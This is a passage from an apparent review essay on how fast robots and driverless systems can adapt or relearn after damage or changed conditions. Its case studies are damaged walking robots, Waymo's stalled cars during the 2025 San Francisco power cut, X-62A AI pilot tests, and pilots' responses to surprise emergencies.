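| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
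| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight test walks to find a new gait. Ninety per cent of the searches took between 24 and 134 seconds. After the makeshift repair, the median search took 29 seconds. A robot arm with jammed or misaligned joints usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

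The search is fast because the slow work of building the repertoire is already done. Each gait has 36 adjustable numbers, and when the researchers ran the same kind of search directly on those numbers, it found no gait that worked. With the repertoire, the search only has to choose among about 13,000 ready-made gaits, each the fastest found for its pattern. These gaits are varied enough that some probably don't depend on the broken part.

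That likelihood depends on the robot's body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later version of the method, which assumes that some gaits for the intact robot also suit the damaged one. The paper notes that this central assumption holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A six-legged robot can still walk after losing a leg, which a two-legged one probably can't. The standard gait is also a weak baseline, because it repeats a fixed pattern and can't respond to damage. A modern policy with memory, such as RMA's, might have slowed down less.

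### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Engineers usually freeze a policy before release and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Until then, the policy does not learn from feedback that would reveal worn joints, changes in customers' habits or changes in owners' goals. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should never stop learning. The claim covers systems that receive a trustworthy reward signal in use and work in a world too complex for any fixed policy to master. It excludes a program that has solved draughts, which has nothing left to learn, and any home robot that seldom receives feedback on how well it did.

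Their main evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect data for the next update. After this training, it showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from each result, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

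The main objection to relearning is that a changing policy is hard to verify. Engineers can test a frozen policy at length, but the results apply only to that set of weights. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, they need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 20 seconds each, that takes one robot nearly 17 hours. If the weights change every ten minutes, no version lasts long enough to complete the test. Testing thousands of simulated copies would be faster, but the robot is relearning because the simulator was wrong about something.

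Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because it either gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to notice the change and retrain it. They recommend monitoring the system constantly, switching between policies in live use to compare them, and keeping a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They argue well against assuming that a policy stays safe because it once passed a test, but they don't explain how to establish that the next update is safe before the system acts on it.

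The commercial examples avoid that difficulty because their mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and the company learns from it within hours. Even so, Lyft's engineers admitted that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they ran extensive live comparisons before using theirs everywhere. A robot on a staircase may not get a second attempt, and its fallback may be the policy that just stopped working.

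A repertoire like Cully and colleagues' is easier to check because its gaits never change. Engineers could test all 13,000 in simulation and remove any that look dangerous before deploying the robot. They still couldn't test each gait against every way the robot might break, so a damaged robot would have to try gaits to find out how they perform.

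## Whether adaptation and relearning can meet a deadline

Cully and colleagues' damaged robot could spend a minute testing gaits because nothing else happened to it during that minute. A robot slipping on a staircase or a car blocking an ambulance has less time. A system that responds to a change by practising can succeed only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + \frac{N\tau}{P} + t_{\text{update}} + t_{\text{check}} < T$$

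Here $N$ is the number of trials needed, $\tau$ is the length of each trial, $P$ is the number of copies practising at once, and $T$ is the time available. The other terms are the times taken to notice the change, update the policy and check the result.

Suppose a robot needs 1,000 trials of two seconds each. One physical robot takes about 33 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes if a person needs ten seconds to reset it after each trial. In simulation, 1,000 copies can each do one trial at the same time. This takes a little over three seconds if each copy moves at about 60 per cent of real time, as in Rudin and colleagues' run with ANYmal.

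Extra copies eventually stop helping, because each round of learning depends on the policy produced by the previous one. If the 1,000 trials have to happen in 20 rounds of 50, the simulated practice takes about a minute even with unlimited copies. Checking can take longer than practising, since a single robot would need 100 minutes, at two seconds per attempt, to complete the 3,000 failure-free attempts needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

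The simulated times also hold only if the simulator can represent the new situation. If it can't, as with the skipping chains on Nehme and colleagues' brick robots, someone has to find out what changed and add it to the simulator before practice can start.

A company with many users can give a policy parallel practice without a simulator. At the request rate that Behdin and colleagues give for Cursor Tab, one 90-minute update cycle covers about 25 million requests. The cycle has to last longer than the computing itself, because the training method needs data from the current version of the policy, so users have to try each new version before the next update can begin.

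### Noticing the change

A policy produces an action for every input, even an unfamiliar one, and the action doesn't show whether the policy was trained on anything similar. The network's estimates can also be misleading. For example, the network in the Go program KataGo often put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until one move before it lost its ring of stones.

Levy and colleagues got more useful signals from SimDist. In two real-world attempts to insert a peg from the same starting position, the predicted value rose steadily during the successful attempt and fell sharply in the other when the robot dropped the peg. Their dynamics model's prediction error also gave a measurable sign of unfamiliar ground. On a recorded climb of the slippery slope, the error was four times as high before the model had learned the surface as it was afterwards.

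These measurements show that a warning signal can exist, but they come from too few runs to establish how reliable an alarm would be. Both signals also arrive late. The value fell after the robot had dropped the peg, and a prediction about a foot can't turn out wrong until the foot has moved.

Avoiding false alarms makes detection even slower. Suppose a monitor checks a robot 50 times a second and wrongly reports a change in 1 per cent of checks. It will raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row adds only 0.04 seconds and, if checks are independent, cuts false alarms to about one every five and a half hours. But successive checks are rarely independent. A shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next, so the monitor may need to wait much longer.

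One false alarm every five and a half hours is a lot if real changes are rare. If the robot meets a new situation once every 100 hours, about 18 of every 19 alarms will be false. Engineers then have to choose between a robot that often stops unnecessarily and one that reacts late.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

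In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the first traffic signals went dark around noon. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96 per cent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

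Some of the stops happened away from dark signals and had other causes, such as heavy traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops, and only about half as many cars were involved.

A queue like this can form quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute, so the staff can answer 70 a minute. At 65 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 75 a minute, 7 per cent above capacity, 275 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, and a new request waits about four minutes for an operator. (The request rates and the one-minute answer time are invented.) Staffing for ordinary days doesn't prevent such a queue, because a power cut makes many cars send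 requests at once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. When a fire broke out near Grant Avenue, the city messaged Waymo at 5:32 p.m. to avoid the area, and the first fire crew arrived four minutes later. A Waymo blocked another crew, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

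Firefighters also had to move a Waymo outside the substation that caused the power cut, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. Waymo says there were no notable problems in those early hours. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service, so stopping new rides didn't clear the streets immediately. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

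Waymo attributes the delays to the queue for human confirmation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. The case is therefore not evidence that training in simulation left the cars unable to handle dark signals.

A single dark signal was also familiar, but it was unusual for so many to fail together, and that is easier to see in data from the whole fleet than from one car. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region gives each car information about its surroundings, which can reduce requests without the car having to learn a new skill. Waymo announced the update within a week of the power cut, so it can help only in later outages.

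### Software changes between test flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022, two programmes used it to test AI pilots trained in simulation. ACE, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, practised dogfighting, while AACO, run by the Air Force Research Laboratory, practised combat at longer range. Both flew against simulated opponents.

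DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them. To respond to such differences, the engineers could switch the aircraft from one program to another in minutes. An AACO official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the AACO team could also update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours.

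DARPA's programme also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but the line count doesn't show how much the trained policies changed. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, about one every two weeks, so the team usually had much longer than a few hours between flights.

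All these changes prepared the software for the next flight, but there is far less time to correct a mistake during a flight. In head-on passes against a piloted F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have met in 1.1 seconds had neither turned. An update that takes hours would come too late to correct a mistake made at that distance.

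The X-62A also shows that engineers can fly an update after less testing if something they already trust can take over from it. Safety pilots sat on board and could disengage the AI independently, though they never had to during ACE's dogfights. The AACO official credited the aircraft's safety trip system with making quick reflights possible.

More recent flights suggest that simulation training still transfers to this aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) quotes a statement about Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion software that claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, but this is a developer's claim about its own product, and a count of test points isn't a success rate. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes 27 interceptions of a real aircraft over eight flights in April 2026. These used live infrared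 data, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. Neither article describes an agent having to relearn anything in flight.

### Reported times against deadlines

The table compares these deadlines with the response times reported for different systems. The stumble deadline is the average interval between changes in conditions in Kumar and colleagues' simulated walking tests. The road deadline is the time the first fire crew took to reach the fire near Grant Avenue.

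| Deadline | Fast enough | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stumble: about 1 second | Kumar and colleagues' robot estimates conditions from the last half second, ten times a second | Cully and colleagues' robot finds a new gait in a median of 66 seconds |
| Head-on pass in the air: 1.1 seconds (Kohler) | SimDist makes a new plan every 0.02 seconds (Levy and colleagues) | AACO's agents fly again within hours of an update (Air Force Research Laboratory) |
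| Road needed by a fire crew: 4 minutes (SFMTA) | Search for a new gait: 66 seconds | Robot arm trained on hardware: about 10 minutes |
| Worst of the power cut: 11 hours (Waymo) | Humanoid retrained in simulation: 15 minutes; Cursor Tab updated: 1.5 to 2 hours (Behdin and colleagues) | Waymo's fleet update: several days |

The table compares only times, and the methods aren't interchangeable. A walking robot's planner can't fly a jet, for example. Several of the times are also incomplete. The 15 minutes for the humanoid don't include correcting the simulator or checking the new policy, and Cully and colleagues' 66 seconds don't include the time the robot takes to detect that it is walking too slowly.

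At the shortest deadlines, only methods that use what the system learned beforehand are fast enough. Relearning usually helps with the next attempt rather than the current one. Levy and colleagues' four-legged robot had to cross 1.82 metres of slippery slope, which takes 3.6 seconds at the highest speed they tested. The shortest practice they report, fifteen minutes, is as long as about 250 crossings. The robot can therefore learn the slope over a day of repeated crossings, but not during its first.

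A longer deadline doesn't guarantee that relearning will succeed. Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. By the arithmetic above, that is enough time for many kinds of retraining, but retraining can't start until someone knows there is a problem. Wu had about five months to train KataGo on ring positions, between December 2022 and May 2023, and the next version of the attack still won nearly half its games.

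### Fallbacks when there isn't enough time

A fallback can allow more time for relearning. If a robot arm stops moving when its monitor raises an alarm, engineers may have days to retrain the arm's policy.

Stopping works only where standing still is safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can a falling robot. A car can, but the San Francisco case shows that the right place to stop depends on what is happening nearby. A car stopped at a junction may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance. The risk also grows with the number of stopped cars, because hundreds may block the other routes too.

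**Handing over to a person** requires someone who is available and can understand the situation in time. The X-62A had a pilot in the cockpit. Waymo's remote staff cost less per vehicle than a person on board, but a surge of requests can overwhelm them, and a car that loses its connection can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, though Waymo doesn't name this as a cause of the delays. According to KQED, a California law now requires operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That would help a fire crew behind a stopped car, but 30 seconds is far too long for a robot that has begun to fall.

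A system can also **switch to search**, working out an answer instead of using the policy's stored one. Speed is not always the obstacle, since SimDist already plans 50 times a second on its four-legged robot, using a laptop, and five times a second on its arm. But search is least useful when the change affects something the model gets wrong. Before SimDist had learned the slippery surface, its model predicted firm footing where the foot would slip, and it chose its movements based on that error. More computing may not help. KataGo still chose losing moves in five ring positions after examining a billion positions for each move.

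The last option is a **simple controller**, such as a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Engineers can test a short rule more thoroughly than a large network, and it takes almost no time to run. Gerstenecker and colleagues' rule-based driver handled nearly all of their altered routes, but its rules were written for those routes. A simple controller can fail as badly as a learned policy when a change breaks one of its assumptions. The hand-designed gait on Cully and colleagues' robot failed in this way when the robot lost a leg.

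One event can disable several fallbacks at once. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic signals, could ask a person to confirm it, and could wait. The power cut put the signals out, overloaded the people handling those requests, and made waiting harmful. It also hit Waymo's facilities, so the company had begun recalling cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. If failures share a cause, engineers who multiply their separate probabilities will underestimate the chance that all the fallbacks fail together.

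### Pilots facing emergencies they had rehearsed

Handing over to a person helps only if the person copes better than the policy. Airline pilots are a useful test case because they practise emergencies in simulators, often knowing which one is coming. In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots could still apply these skills when the emergency came as a surprise.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* summarises an experiment in which eighteen pilots faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When the event was unexpected, they responded more slowly and were worse at carrying out the correct procedure. The review also describes a 1999 study by Beringer and Howard, in which pilots responded more slowly, and sometimes in harmful ways, when their automated controls malfunctioned.

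Predictable practice can therefore narrow people's skills too. Unlike an Atari agent facing stationary cars, the pilots had practised the right response, but they had to recognise when to use it. The reviewers think surprise may also have slowed the pilots by startling them, but Casner and colleagues took no physiological measurements that could confirm this.

The pilots also did worse after a change than the people in Blüml and colleagues' study, most of whom improved when their Atari game was altered. Those players had 15 minutes to experiment and lost only points when they made a mistake, whereas a pilot in a stall near the ground has to get the first response right.

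The average time a prepared operator needs to take control is too optimistic an estimate for a system that hands control to a person, because the handover happens when something unexpected has gone wrong and the person may not have been thinking about the task at all. Airlines can't rehearse every emergency, but they can make the timing and type of the ones they do rehearse less predictable. Training for people who supervise robots and driverless cars can do the same.
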